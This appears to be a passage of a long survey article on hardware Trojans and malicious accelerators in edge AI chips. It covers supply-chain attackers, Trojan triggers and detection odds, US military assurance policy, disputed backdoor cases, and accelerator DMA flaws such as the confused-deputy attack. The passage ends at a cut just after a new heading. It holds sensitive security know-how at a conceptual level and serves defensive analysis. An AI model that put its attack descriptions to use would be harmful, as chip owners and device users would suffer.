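# Untrusted edge AI hardware: hardware Trojans, malicious accelerators and computation on private data

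## What it means to distrust a chip

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on the device that collects the data, such as a camera, car, phone or wearable heart monitor, instead of in a distant data centre. These devices have little memory, computing power or battery life to spare, so manufacturers increasingly fit them with an accelerator, which is a chip, or part of one, that runs neural networks fast. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the trend to concerns about privacy and connectivity, and lists smart surveillance, healthcare and autonomous vehicles among the applications.

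The buyer of an edge AI chip cannot easily look inside it, and several companies in different countries have usually handled its design. An organisation that distrusts its chips plans the rest of the device, and the way it computes, as if an adversary had altered the chip or controlled it. Planning this way is expensive, and whether it is sensible depends on who could have changed the chip, what the change could do, and how likely a test is to find it.

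### From specification to the field

A chip starts as a specification, which sets out what the chip must do and the requirements for its size, speed and power use. Engineers then describe the circuit in a language that resembles program code. Software converts this code into a netlist, which lists every logic gate and its connections, and then converts the netlist into a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. A factory called a foundry makes the chip from the layout. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's Agency for Innovation in Cybersecurity, follows a design through these stages and lists who could tamper with it along the way.

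They assumed the specification itself could be trusted, which is not always safe. CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes an attack in which someone breaks into the system where a chip maker stores its customers' requirements and rewrites them. It rates the likelihood as low and the severity as high. A chip built to the altered requirements will match its specification, so comparing the two won't reveal the attack.

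Most chip designers license parts of their circuits from other companies (third-party IP blocks, for "intellectual property"), and the seller of a block can hide something in it. An attacker can also work through the design software, which handles the entire circuit. Areno (2020), in *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, a white paper for Intel, describes tools that add a hidden circuit to an otherwise correct unit or copy design files to an outside server. Design tools also contain code from other suppliers. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, examined the open-source libraries and plug-ins in these tools and derived 717 possible attack paths, of which they judged 60 highly feasible. They carried out three of them on an open-source design flow, so most of the 717 remain theoretical.

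Many chip owners then send the code or netlist to an outside design firm, which produces the layout. Nearly all of them send the layout to an outside foundry because a modern factory costs too much to own. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single person with access to the files could carry out a foundry attack by swapping a standard cell, a prefabricated logic element, for another from the same library. Normal production would then build the swap into the silicon, where no software update can remove it.

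Opportunities to tamper with a chip after manufacture are cruder. An employee at the packaging plant could add an antenna inside the package. Areno lists testers who falsify results to hide an earlier change, insiders who load weak encryption keys while configuring the chip, and thieves who alter a product in transit, after the most thorough tests. Repair shops and refurbishers have legitimate reasons to reprogram a device, which *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) identifies as good cover for someone who wants to change its firmware, the software built into the hardware.

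Sisejkovic and colleagues tried to rank these attackers by effort and impact. They first score effort by how hard the design is to understand in the form the attacker holds, from 1 for code to 5 for a finished device. They halve that score if the attacker works outside the owner's premises. They score impact by multiplying two factors, each worth 1 or 2, one for how freely the attacker can act and one for direct access to the design.

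| Attacker | What the attacker changes | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the chip's owner | Circuit code | 1 | 2 |
| Seller of a block to the chip's owner | Code of the block | 1 | 1 |
| Employee of an outside design firm | Circuit code | 0.5 | 4 |
| Employee of the foundry | Layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Employee of the packaging plant | Packaged chip | 2 | 2 |
| Employee of the firm that resells the device | Whole device, by exchange | 2.5 | 2 |

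These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they leave out what a firm would lose if a customer caught it. The ranking still makes sense, because the outside design firm holds the design in its most readable form and works unobserved. The researchers also scored each attacker as acting alone, though they suggest that cooperation may be more likely for a targeted attack. In their example, an insider reveals that a processor will go into an aircraft's control unit, the design firm adds a circuit that halts the processor on a radio signal, the packaging plant mounts the antenna, and an employee of the aircraft builder installs the chip in the chosen plane.

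### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit that makes the chip misbehave or leak information. It usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is the harm it then does. The trigger can be an input pattern, a sensor reading, a radio signal or a count of clock cycles, which could let the chip work normally for its first month, for example. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active, which makes them easier to notice.

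An attacker has to understand the design to choose the payload's effect precisely. Without that understanding, they can still insert a gate that flips the signal on a random wire, but they cannot predict what effect it will have, if any. Readable circuit code is therefore more useful to an attacker than a finished chip.

Researchers at the University of Florida planted a Trojan to demonstrate a verification assistant. *VeriChat* (2026) describes a third-party block for AES, a standard encryption method, with an extra circuit that checks incoming data for three particular bytes in a row. When they arrive, the circuit leaks the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. Until then, the block appears normal. The team found the Trojan with its own tool, but because it had also planted the Trojan, the test provides little evidence of how well the tool would detect someone else's.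 As of January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed Trojan outside the laboratory.

### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger fires on one pattern of *n* bits, and a tester feeds the chip random inputs. Each input matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance of at least one match in *N* inputs is 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)ᴺ, which is close to *N*/2ⁿ when that fraction is small. The average wait for a match is 2ⁿ inputs.

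A three-byte pattern has 24 bits, so a random input matches it with a probability of 1 in 2²⁴ (16,777,216), or about 6 in 100 million. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) gives this figure for the Florida Trojan. A test with a million random inputs would have about a 6% chance of triggering it. A longer test would catch it, since at a billion random inputs a second the pattern would appear after 17 milliseconds on average.

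Even a patient tester is unlikely to find a 64-bit pattern. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible patterns, so at a billion tests a second the average wait is 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 585 years. A full year of testing at that speed would have less than a 0.2% chance of success. The extra 40 bits require a few dozen more logic gates, and the attacker, who knows the pattern, needs to send it only once.

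Areno considers it statistically impossible in most cases to try every input, and even a tester who sets off the trigger has to notice the effect. The Florida Trojan leaks through a status light, so a test that compares only the encrypted output with the expected one would pass the chip. A Trojan can also be found by examining the circuit instead of its behaviour. The Florida tool counted the memory elements in the block and flagged several that the block had no use for. But this requires the design files, which the buyer of a finished chip seldom has.

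### Trojans, accidental flaws and attacks on a device in hand

A chip can be dangerous without containing a Trojan, because attackers also exploit designers' mistakes. A Trojan differs from a mistake in intent. Sisejkovic and colleagues treat an unintended change as only a fault, and Hashmat and colleagues likewise distinguish accidental weaknesses in design software from deliberate interference. The circuit may look the same in both cases, and a saboteur has good reason to pass off a Trojan as a mistake.

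Someone who holds the device can also attack a chip that was built exactly as designed. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods. An attacker can remove the memory and read the data left in it after the power goes off, probe the wires between memory and accelerator, or disturb the supply voltage or clock until the accelerator makes errors. The attacker in *PermuteV* (2025) only needs to hold a probe near the device and record its electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the data inside.

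Flaws and physical attacks often go together. TROPIC01, a security chip from the Prague company Tropic Square, had a weakness in its start-up process that let an attacker skip the signature check and run any firmware. Nobody is known to have planted it. To exploit it, an attacker needed physical possession of the chip and about $30,000 worth of laser equipment, according to Lupa.cz's *Český bezpečnostní čip má bezpečnostní díru. Firma o ní transparentně informuje*. The company offered a firmware patch and planned a hardware fix for the next version.

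Different threats to a chip need different remedies. Comparing a finished chip with its layout can reveal what a foundry changed, but not a mistake or a seller's Trojan that was already in the layout. It also does not protect the chip from laser attacks.

### What an attacker is after, and how far the attacker will go

Security engineers classify harm by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means that the data stay secret, integrity that the data and the answer are correct, and availability that the system keeps working. Lee and colleagues explain that for an AI chip, confidentiality covers both a patient's records and the neural network's own parameters, which may have been very expensive to produce. Integrity is easily lost because small changes to the input or the parameters can make a right answer wrong. Availability can affect safety in a self-driving car, where a late decision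 does harm. A Trojan can attack confidentiality by leaking data, integrity by flipping bits, and availability by draining the battery.

Cryptographers also distinguish adversaries by how they behave. A semi-honest adversary follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn secrets from all the data it handles. A malicious adversary may also deviate from the protocol in any way. For example, if a semi-honest adversary controls an accelerator that multiplies two tables of numbers, the accelerator returns the right product but keeps a copy of the inputs. A malicious adversary could also make it return a wrong product, perhaps for only one input in a billion, or return nothing.

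Many schemes for private computation protect only against semi-honest adversaries, which follow the protocol but try to learn private data. This usually adds much less overhead than protecting against malicious adversaries, which may also corrupt the computation. But semi-honest behavior is a strange thing to assume of a chip from a doubtful source, because a saboteur who can add a circuit that copies data can usually add one that corrupts it, and the owner does not know which was added. A semi-honest guarantee still covers a Trojan that leaks data and otherwise computes correctly, but it does not protect against wrong answers.

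### Why edge devices are more exposed

A Trojan inserted at the foundry is present wherever the chip is installed, but an attacker can use it more easily in a roadside camera than in a data centre. Someone standing in front of the camera can show it the trigger or pick up a weak radio signal, and can also try physical attacks that need no Trojan. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) contrasts servers in hardened buildings with devices in factories, public spaces and remote sites, where strangers can open and study them and their firmware may go unpatched for long periods.

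Such devices are also hard to defend because their resources are limited. According to *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), many run on batteries in sealed or passively cooled cases and have too little computing power for constant monitoring. Unlike a server, a wearable sensor usually can't support a second machine to monitor it.

However, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that running a model locally keeps the data off the network and leaves only the device to attack. Data centres are also vulnerable. Lee and colleagues cite side-channel attacks that work remotely, through power-monitoring software or hardware that several customers share. They add that an accelerator performs so many operations at once that its emissions are hard to interpret. Edge devices are more exposed than data centres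 mainly because an attacker can take one home and attack it repeatedly.

### What the owner still has to trust

Any defence has to trust some part of the system. Lee and colleagues sort attacks by which parts remain trustworthy. Encrypting the data that leave the accelerator helps a good deal if only the memory and wiring outside it are suspect, but does little against a Trojan inside the accelerator, where the data are unencrypted. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is clean when it reaches the foundry and that the attacker only swaps cells, because they see no practical defence against a foundry that can do anything.

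Defences shift trust in the same way. Homomorphic encryption lets a chip compute on encrypted data, but another device has to encrypt the input and hold the key that decrypts the result. A secure enclave is a processor region meant to protect code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. It computes on unencrypted data, so its protection depends on the processor being sound. Assessing any such defence therefore requires knowing which component can still read the unencrypted data or holds the key, and what reason there is to trust that component.

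## Why the US military plans for sabotaged chips, and how good the evidence is

Most chips in US military equipment are standard parts that anyone can buy. Where no standard part will do, a defence contractor designs a custom chip and a foundry makes it. For custom chips, the Defense Department, which recent official documents call the Department of War, has long relied on "trusted foundries" and other trusted suppliers. A defence agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, inspects and accredits them.

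The trusted foundry arrangement protects less than its name suggests. In 2023 Congress had the Air Force's chief scientist review it with a panel of 27 experts. Coleman (2023) explains in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* that a trusted foundry mainly keeps classified designs away from people without a security clearance. The arrangement rests on the assumption that ordinary commercial quality control will make the chip match its design. The panel concluded that it is reasonable to think cleared employees have not tampered with a chip, but that nobody can prove it.

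### From trusted foundries to zero trust

Senior officials began to argue against the model in public in 2019, mainly because of performance. A security policy that tied the Defense Department to old factories would not make it secure. Porter (2019), in *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security*, put the performance gain from moving from 130-nanometre manufacturing to the newer 10-nanometre process at five to ten times. Porter wrote that neural networks running at the edge would need the newest processes of all because they have to do a lot of work with little power.

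Porter, then a deputy under secretary of defense, borrowed the alternative from computer networking. Network engineers used to guard the boundary and trust everyone inside it. Under "zero trust", they assume an intruder is already inside and check every request. For chips, this means the buyer trusts no factory by default and accepts a chip only when data from its design, manufacture and testing support doing so.

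Mark Lewis, the department's director of research and engineering for modernization, went further in May 2020, saying that the trusted foundry model had failed. DefenceTalk's *US Defense Adopts 'Zero Trust' Approach to Buying Microelectronics* (2020), a reprint of the department's press release, gives two reasons. The military bought too few chips to justify investment by the foundries that follow its rules, so some of their products were two generations behind the commercial market. The model also offered little protection against insiders, who Lewis said were often the biggest threat because they had already passed the security checks. He said the technology to validate chips from any source already existed.

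Neither Porter nor Lewis cited a Trojan found in a military chip. The department wanted to buy from factories it could not supervise, so it had to assume the worst about their products.

### Quantifiable assurance and its critics

The department named its version of zero trust "quantifiable assurance". The team responsible for a chip lists the possible attacks, estimates the risk of each, chooses defences and justifies the remaining risk. Government laboratories then check the analysis. Much of the data comes from records that foundries already keep for quality control. An unexplained production delay, for example, might mean someone had time to tamper with a batch.

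The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reviewed progress two years after Lewis's speech. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed Congress's January 1, 2021, deadline for new supply-chain security standards. Officials blamed a late start, the pandemic and staff turnover. The National Security Agency (NSA), which was supposed to help lead the work and analyse the threats, had declined the role in April 2021 because it could not expand quickly enough. Money was less of a problem, as the president's 2022 budget had requested $243.2 million for secure design and the new method.

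Officials gave DoD OIG a fuller account of why the old model no longer worked for advanced chips. A modern factory needs specialists so rare that it has to recruit them worldwide, which conflicts with rules that favour cleared Americans. But the deputy under secretary wrote in April 2022 that the department could not plan a transition until the new method was proven, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's confidence in 2020. The inspectors took no position on which model offers better protection.

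A military GPS receiver was an early test. Its designers needed a manufacturing process that no accredited foundry offered, so they left the specifically military functions out of the chip and arranged to program them in after manufacture, so that the foundry would never see them. The State Department agreed that the unprogrammed chip did not fall under arms export rules. Getting access to the technology this way took more than two years, according to Coleman. The method makes targeted sabotage harder because the foundry knows less about what it is making, but it does not stop someone there from altering the circuit.

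Defence contractors also had doubts. *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a white paper from the National Defense Industrial Association, called the idea immature, with unknown costs and effectiveness, and warned that it could create a false sense of security. Part of the problem is that chip supply chains, unlike networks, rarely have spare routes. A network operator can usually cut off a suspicious machine and deliver the service another way.

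Two of the paper's eleven principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which runs the trusted foundry and stood to lose from a change. Others worked for companies that sell chip design and verification software and might have gained from one. The objection about cost is valid regardless of who raised it, because nobody had published a reliable figure. Even for the existing kind of protection, classified handling, Coleman found estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding it to a commercial production line, and dismissed them as not credible without supporting analysis.

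Coleman's panel also rejected the name, concluding that assurance cannot be measured, though an expert can evaluate it from evidence. A trial with three chips, made by Intel and GlobalFoundries, showed that the companies already collected nearly all the data the department wanted. But they were reluctant to share it, and it arrived in different formats and daunting quantities. The trial also treated every threat as equally risky because nobody had estimated how likely each one was.

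The panel thought the department had been guarding the wrong stage. It rated the risk of tampering as high during design, packaging, testing and configuration, but only medium to low during mask making and wafer fabrication, the two steps that turn a layout into silicon. The German ranking described earlier put a foundry employee among the attackers with the greatest impact, but the panel's rating also reflects how likely an attack is to succeed. Coleman agreed that tampering at the foundry would have severe consequences but thought it unlikely to succeed, because the newest factories are highly automated and measure their products constantly. It is less clear whether those measurements would catch a single swapped logic cell, the attack that Dorschel and colleagues describe.

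The panel found a larger gap in the method's coverage. The department was developing quantifiable assurance for custom and programmable chips, but most of what it buys is standard commercial parts. The method would therefore not cover an AI accelerator bought from a catalogue.

The current policy is a compromise. The Department of Defense instruction *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, in effect since June 27, 2025, directs the armed services to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. For their wider needs, the services may use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or another risk-based method approved by the head of the service. The instruction defines evidence-based assurance as justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of data, and it counts the use of an accredited supplier as one piece of evidence. It does not use the terms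 "zero trust" or "quantifiable assurance".

### How the NSA ranks threats

In *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), the NSA defines three levels of assurance to decide which attacks are worth defending against. Level 1 is for systems whose failure would do harm but leave essential military operations intact. At Level 2, a failure would have grave consequences, though the Defense Department could bring backup capabilities into service. At Level 3, a failure could spread across many systems and might threaten the government's existence.

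Five factors determine the level at which a threat first matters. Access, technology and investment describe what the adversary would need for the attack. The other two, the value of the effect and targetability, describe what the adversary would get from it. Targetability is how well the adversary can control where and when the attack happens.

| Factor | Level 1 threats | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
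|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy way in, such as a network connected to the internet | One difficult way in, such as a cleared employee, or several easy ones | Several difficult ways in |
| Technology | Public tools and published research | Techniques known to be practical but not on sale | Techniques that a known adversary could feasibly develop |
| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national programme |
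| Value of effect | Disables or takes over the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls the target and timing | The attack reaches only some systems, and the attacker cannot choose which | The attacker can hardly aim or predict the effect |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. A Level 1 system needs protection only against attacks that are both cheap and useful. *DoD Microelectronics FPGA LoA1 Best Practices*, an NSA companion guide to programmable chips, describes these as the most likely attacks. A Level 3 system also needs protection against expensive attacks and clumsy ones.

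Suppose the seller of a third-party block hides a circuit in it that stops the processor when a certain data pattern arrives. Under the NSA's criteria, this is a Level 1 threat if the seller is a foreign-owned company and needs no more than six person-years of work. The radio-controlled Trojan in the earlier aircraft example would do similar damage, but it needed accomplices at several companies, which makes it a Level 2 or Level 3 threat. A team building a Level 1 system could ignore that Trojan.

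The threshold for Level 1 is low. NSA counts any internet-connected network in the supply chain as an easy way in, however secure it is, and likewise any single American without a security clearance. Almost every commercial chip has at least one of these in its supply chain. Six person-years of work would cost $1.8 million at an assumed $300,000 per person-year, which is a small sum for a government.

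A component can have a lower level than the system around it only if an attacker could not use it to reach something more important. The NSA gives the example of a simple power-distribution part that looks unimportant but could bring down the whole system. Components that share an unfiltered connection must all have the level that the most critical one needs. An accelerator that only labels camera images would therefore need the same protection as a flight computer if the two shared an unfiltered data connection.

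On August 25, 2026, the agency applied this scheme to custom chips, or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), by publishing a catalogue of threats and a guide to Level 1 defences. According to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the catalogue sorts the ways an adversary could compromise a chip into 18 categories, including altered requirements, design software and third-party blocks. The guide, the first of three, offers a choice of defences. Programmable chips, which are easier to change after manufacture, had guides for all three levels by June 2023, according to the publication list in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*.

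Rambus, a company that licenses security circuits to chip makers, reports that the new guide still requires military programmes to use accredited suppliers, such as trusted foundries, unless they request a waiver. If any step happens outside an accredited company, the programme should add its own checks for that step.

The guide also leaves out much that matters for AI. It does not cover firmware or other software that runs on the chip, so it does not address backdoors in the neural network itself. It treats confidentiality mostly as a separate security matter, which excludes many Trojans that only copy data. It is written mainly for packages that contain a single piece of silicon, while the largest AI accelerators combine a processor with stacks of memory.

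### When a small risk justifies a large expense

Coleman describes risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much would be lost if it happened. In the simplest version, a defence is worth buying if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of sabotage over the life of the system, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the fraction of the risk that the defence removes, and *C* is the cost of the defence. Dividing by *r* × *L* gives the probability at which the defence starts to pay, *C*/(*r* × *L*).

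In an invented example, a defence costs $20 million and halves the risk of sabotage. If sabotage would cost $10 billion because it grounds a fleet of aircraft in wartime, the defence pays for itself once the probability of sabotage exceeds 0.4%. If the same defence protects a line of shop cameras whose failure would cost $50 million, the probability has to exceed 80%. A general and a camera maker could therefore agree on the chance of sabotage and still make opposite decisions about the defence.

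A Trojan is also more dangerous than an ordinary fault because it can be in every copy of a chip. Engineers protect aircraft against random failures by installing spares. Two independent parts that each fail once in a thousand flights will fail together about once in a million. That calculation doesn't hold if both parts contain the same Trojan and an enemy can trigger it. This is why the NSA gives so much weight to failures that spread.

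Nobody knows *p*, however. Insurers estimate the probability of a fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of sabotaged chips. The NSA instead measures likelihood by combining what an attack would cost the adversary with what the adversary would gain. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but a much less reliable guide to whether any of them will happen, because a government may be able to afford an attack and never attempt it.

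An adversary also has simpler options. Stealing a password or exploiting a software bug requires no accomplice in a factory, and Coleman's panel thought attackers would find almost everything else easier to attack than an advanced foundry. The NSA does treat the risk of discovery and the effort of gaining access as drawbacks for the adversary. But a Trojan in silicon outlasts most software bugs, and a government that wants to disable a weapon in a war ten years from now might consider that worth the trouble.

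Porter's original point was that refusing to take a risk can also do harm, because a drone with a slow chip may lose to a drone with a fast one. British safety regulators ask firms to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", weighing it against the time, trouble and money needed to control it. Coleman recommended that the Pentagon think the same way. In practice it already did, as the panel knew of no military programme that had made chips with the aim of reducing risk regardless of cost.

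### Microsoft's version for commercial customers

Companies that sell edge AI have started to use similar language. In September 2026, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* argued that when models run on local devices, the customer has to make decisions about trust that a cloud provider used to make. The model, the data, the passwords and the controls for physical machinery may all be on one device in a factory or shop, where an attacker can reach it.

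Microsoft's remedy is to give a device nothing valuable until it has produced evidence about itself. The hardware signs a statement of what software is running, called an attestation, and separate records show where the model and other files came from. If both are satisfactory, the device receives the keys it needs, but its access expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. A simple rule-based program outside the model decides which of the model's proposed actions may go ahead, since an attacker may be able to manipulate the model through its inputs.

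This applies zero trust to everything above the chip. The chain of evidence ends at the chip itself, which the customer has chosen to trust, and a sabotaged chip could sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Microsoft warns that the accelerator and its driver software add to what the customer has to trust. But its scheme assumes a hostile location and sound silicon, while the Pentagon worries that the silicon may have been sabotaged before it arrived. Microsoft's assumption is probably reasonable for most businesses, because intruders in shops are far more common than Trojans from foundries.

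### The ProASIC3 dispute

Public accusations of sabotage are one way to test whether the military's fear is realistic. One of the best documented is a 2012 claim about the ProASIC3, a programmable chip that the American company Actel developed and sold for military and industrial use. Microsemi, another American company, had bought Actel by then.

In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) examined the chip's test port, a set of pins that engineers use to check and program it. They first studied files from Actel's software to learn the port's commands. Then they built a circuit board to send the chip undocumented commands, and measured the chip's power use to work out what each one did. Some commands needed a secret key, which they extracted within hours from tiny variations in power use. With the key, they could read the customer's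 design back out of the chip through a function that no update could remove. The manufacturer had said that no method for reading out the design existed.

Reports soon spread that China had put a back door in American military chips. Robert Graham, a security researcher, rejected this in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012). He accepted that the researchers had found a back door but saw no evidence that it was malicious or that China was involved. Manufacturers need a way to test their products, and he estimated that about a fifth of home routers had a back door, usually because a programmer had forgotten to disable a debugging tool.

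The researchers agreed that China was not behind the backdoor. Skorobogatov said in ZDNet Australia's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* that Actel itself had inserted the function. But the researchers had helped cause the confusion. Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* reproduces an earlier letter to government officials that mentioned British fears of Chinese sabotage, described the chip as manufactured in China and asked for funding. Woods worked for Quo Vadis Labs, the company promoting the scanning technique.

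Microsemi denied that the chip had any feature designed to bypass the customer's security. In its statement, quoted in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said it disabled the test facility in every chip it shipped, and that opening the facility in a programmed chip required the customer's own passcode. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

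The two sides therefore agree that the chip contained a test interface but disagree about whether an outsider could use it without the customer's permission. The experiments are good evidence that an outsider could. They are not evidence of sabotage, and the chip's own maker built the interface, whereas the Pentagon was worried about foreign factories. Buyers still have reason to worry, because anyone who learned the key could use the interface, whatever its designers intended.

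### Supermicro and the H20

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese agents had bribed or pressured factories into adding a chip the size of a grain of rice to some circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server maker. The magazine cited 17 unnamed people and said the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has shown the public an altered board. A company's own investigation can't settle the matter, but many people had the boards and a motive to look. A physical implant would have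 been easy for them to photograph and take apart. Even if the story were true, it would describe an extra part soldered to a board, not a Trojan inside a chip.

China has raised similar suspicions about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches.

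There were indeed calls in Congress for location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. It was not law when the regulator summoned Nvidia, and a bill is not evidence of what existing chips contain. A location check openly required by law would not be a Trojan either. But a foreign buyer can see from the bill that the supplier's government wants chips to report their location, and would be naive to ignore that when deciding how far to trust the next model.

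### What the missing cases are worth

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in an AI accelerator in actual use, though researchers have built such Trojans in laboratories. The harder people have looked for one in use, the more reassuring the lack of a confirmed case should be.

Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that a particular model of chip contains a Trojan, and let *d* be the probability that someone would have found and published it by now if it did. After a period without any such report, the probability becomes

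*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 1% and a Trojan would have had a 90% chance of becoming known, the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If that chance were only 10%, the probability would fall only to 0.9%.

The second figure is probably closer for most accelerators, because inspecting a finished chip is slow and expensive, few owners attempt it, and a government that found a Trojan in a weapon might keep quiet. The first figure is closer for Supermicro's boards, which many people could examine with ordinary tools. The silence since 2018 is therefore strong evidence against Bloomberg's story but only weak evidence against the Pentagon's assumption.

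## Edge accelerators that can reach the host's memory

The harm a sabotaged accelerator could do depends partly on how much of the device's memory it can reach. Edge devices usually have one main memory, which holds passwords, encryption keys, camera images and the operating system. The accelerator reads its input from this memory and writes its results back. A few controls between the accelerator and the memory determine whether it can also read the passwords, and researchers have repeatedly found these controls weak or switched off.

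### Direct memory access

Most systems use direct memory access (DMA) to move data to and from the accelerator, because copying every image and answer would leave the main processor little time for anything else. A driver, the software that operates the accelerator for the operating system, gives it the data's location and starts it. The accelerator then fetches the data and stores the results without the processor's help. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a study of attacks through plug-in devices, warns that a malicious device with DMA could access all of physical memory, even if it was meant to use only a small part. It could steal secrets or insert its own code.

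The main protection is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory. The operating system gives it a table of the memory pages that a device may use, usually 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) each. When the accelerator requests an address, the IOMMU looks it up in the table and converts it to a physical location in memory. If the table has no entry for it, the IOMMU refuses the request. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) compares the IOMMU with the similar unit that has kept programs on a processor out of each other's memory since the 1960s.

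*sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three designs for accelerators inside a device's main chip. Some have their own DMA engine behind an IOMMU, some use their own memory management unit, and some share a processor core's route to memory and rely on its checks. The paper adds that accelerators in phones can typically reach the processor's secure memory, which holds data such as the owner's facial features.

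### Why manufacturers loosen the controls

Looking up every address takes time, so an IOMMU keeps recently used table entries in a small, fast store. A store with 64 entries, a size that Markettos and colleagues cite, covers 64 pages of 4 KiB each, or 256 KiB of memory. A small image-recognition network with four million one-byte weights takes up nearly a thousand pages, so the IOMMU must keep fetching entries from main memory while the accelerator waits. Feng and colleagues put the loss at up to 15–20% of an accelerator's speed in real applications.

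With larger pages of 2 MiB, the same 64 entries cover 128 MiB, but each entry exposes 2 MiB of memory even if the accelerator needs only a few bytes of it.

Withdrawing access is also slow. When the accelerator finishes, the operating system should delete the entry and wait for the IOMMU to discard its stored copy. Markettos and colleagues cite a measurement in which this wait cut a fast device's throughput by as much as 80%. Many systems therefore let the device keep its access a little longer. The simplest way to save time is to give the accelerator permanent access to one large block of memory, and a manufacturer has an obvious reason to do this if its customers compare chips by speed.

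### Speed Kills

Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, examined whether these shortcuts let an ordinary program carry out "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program gets a more privileged component to do something the program itself has no permission to do. GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* describes the underlying weakness as a failure to preserve where a request came from, which makes the request appear to come from the intermediary.

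Danduri's slides from an earlier stage of the work, also titled *Speed Kills*, explain how an accelerator can end up accessing memory for a program that has no right to it. The application prepares a list of commands for the accelerator, including the memory addresses to use, in memory shared by the application, the operating system and the accelerator. The driver passes the list on. On the main processor, each program has its own table of permitted memory, but the accelerator has a single table for all programs and no record of which program sent which command. It therefore can't tell whether a program had the right to use the address it named.

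Keeping the operating system's memory out of that table would therefore not be enough, because one application could still use the accelerator to read or change another's data, such as a photograph submitted for analysis.

To find out how common the problem was, Danduri and Machiry built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a large language model to help collect the relevant facts about an accelerator. It combines static analysis, which examines software without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes software as it runs. They then assessed accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Amazon Web Services and Rockchip, and found that an attack was feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that the flaw affects over 128 systems-on-chip (chips that combine a processor, an accelerator and other parts) and over 100 million devices.

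Those devices have a vulnerable design, which does not mean that anyone has attacked them. An attacker first has to run a program on the device or take over one that is already there. This is easier on a phone, where people install applications from many sources, than on a camera that runs only its maker's software. The researchers chose popular vendors, so six out of seven is not an estimate of how many accelerators are vulnerable overall.

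The vendors acknowledged the findings, according to *Speed Kills*, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists them as CVE-2025-66425. No vendor appears to have published a detailed reply or a patch.

Danduri suggested two repairs. The driver could check every address in a command list before passing it on, although vendors might first have to disclose how their closed software builds these lists. Or the accelerator could check with the main processor that a command may use a memory region before reading or writing there. The 2026 paper proposes a check on demand, which slowed programs by about 15% in a simulator. The slowdown may vary a lot between programs. An automated summary of Danduri and Machiry's results lists 0.56% for a matrix multiplication and 47% for MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network. If the second figure is right, some vendors will be reluctant to adopt the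 defence.

### From a flawed chip to a malicious one

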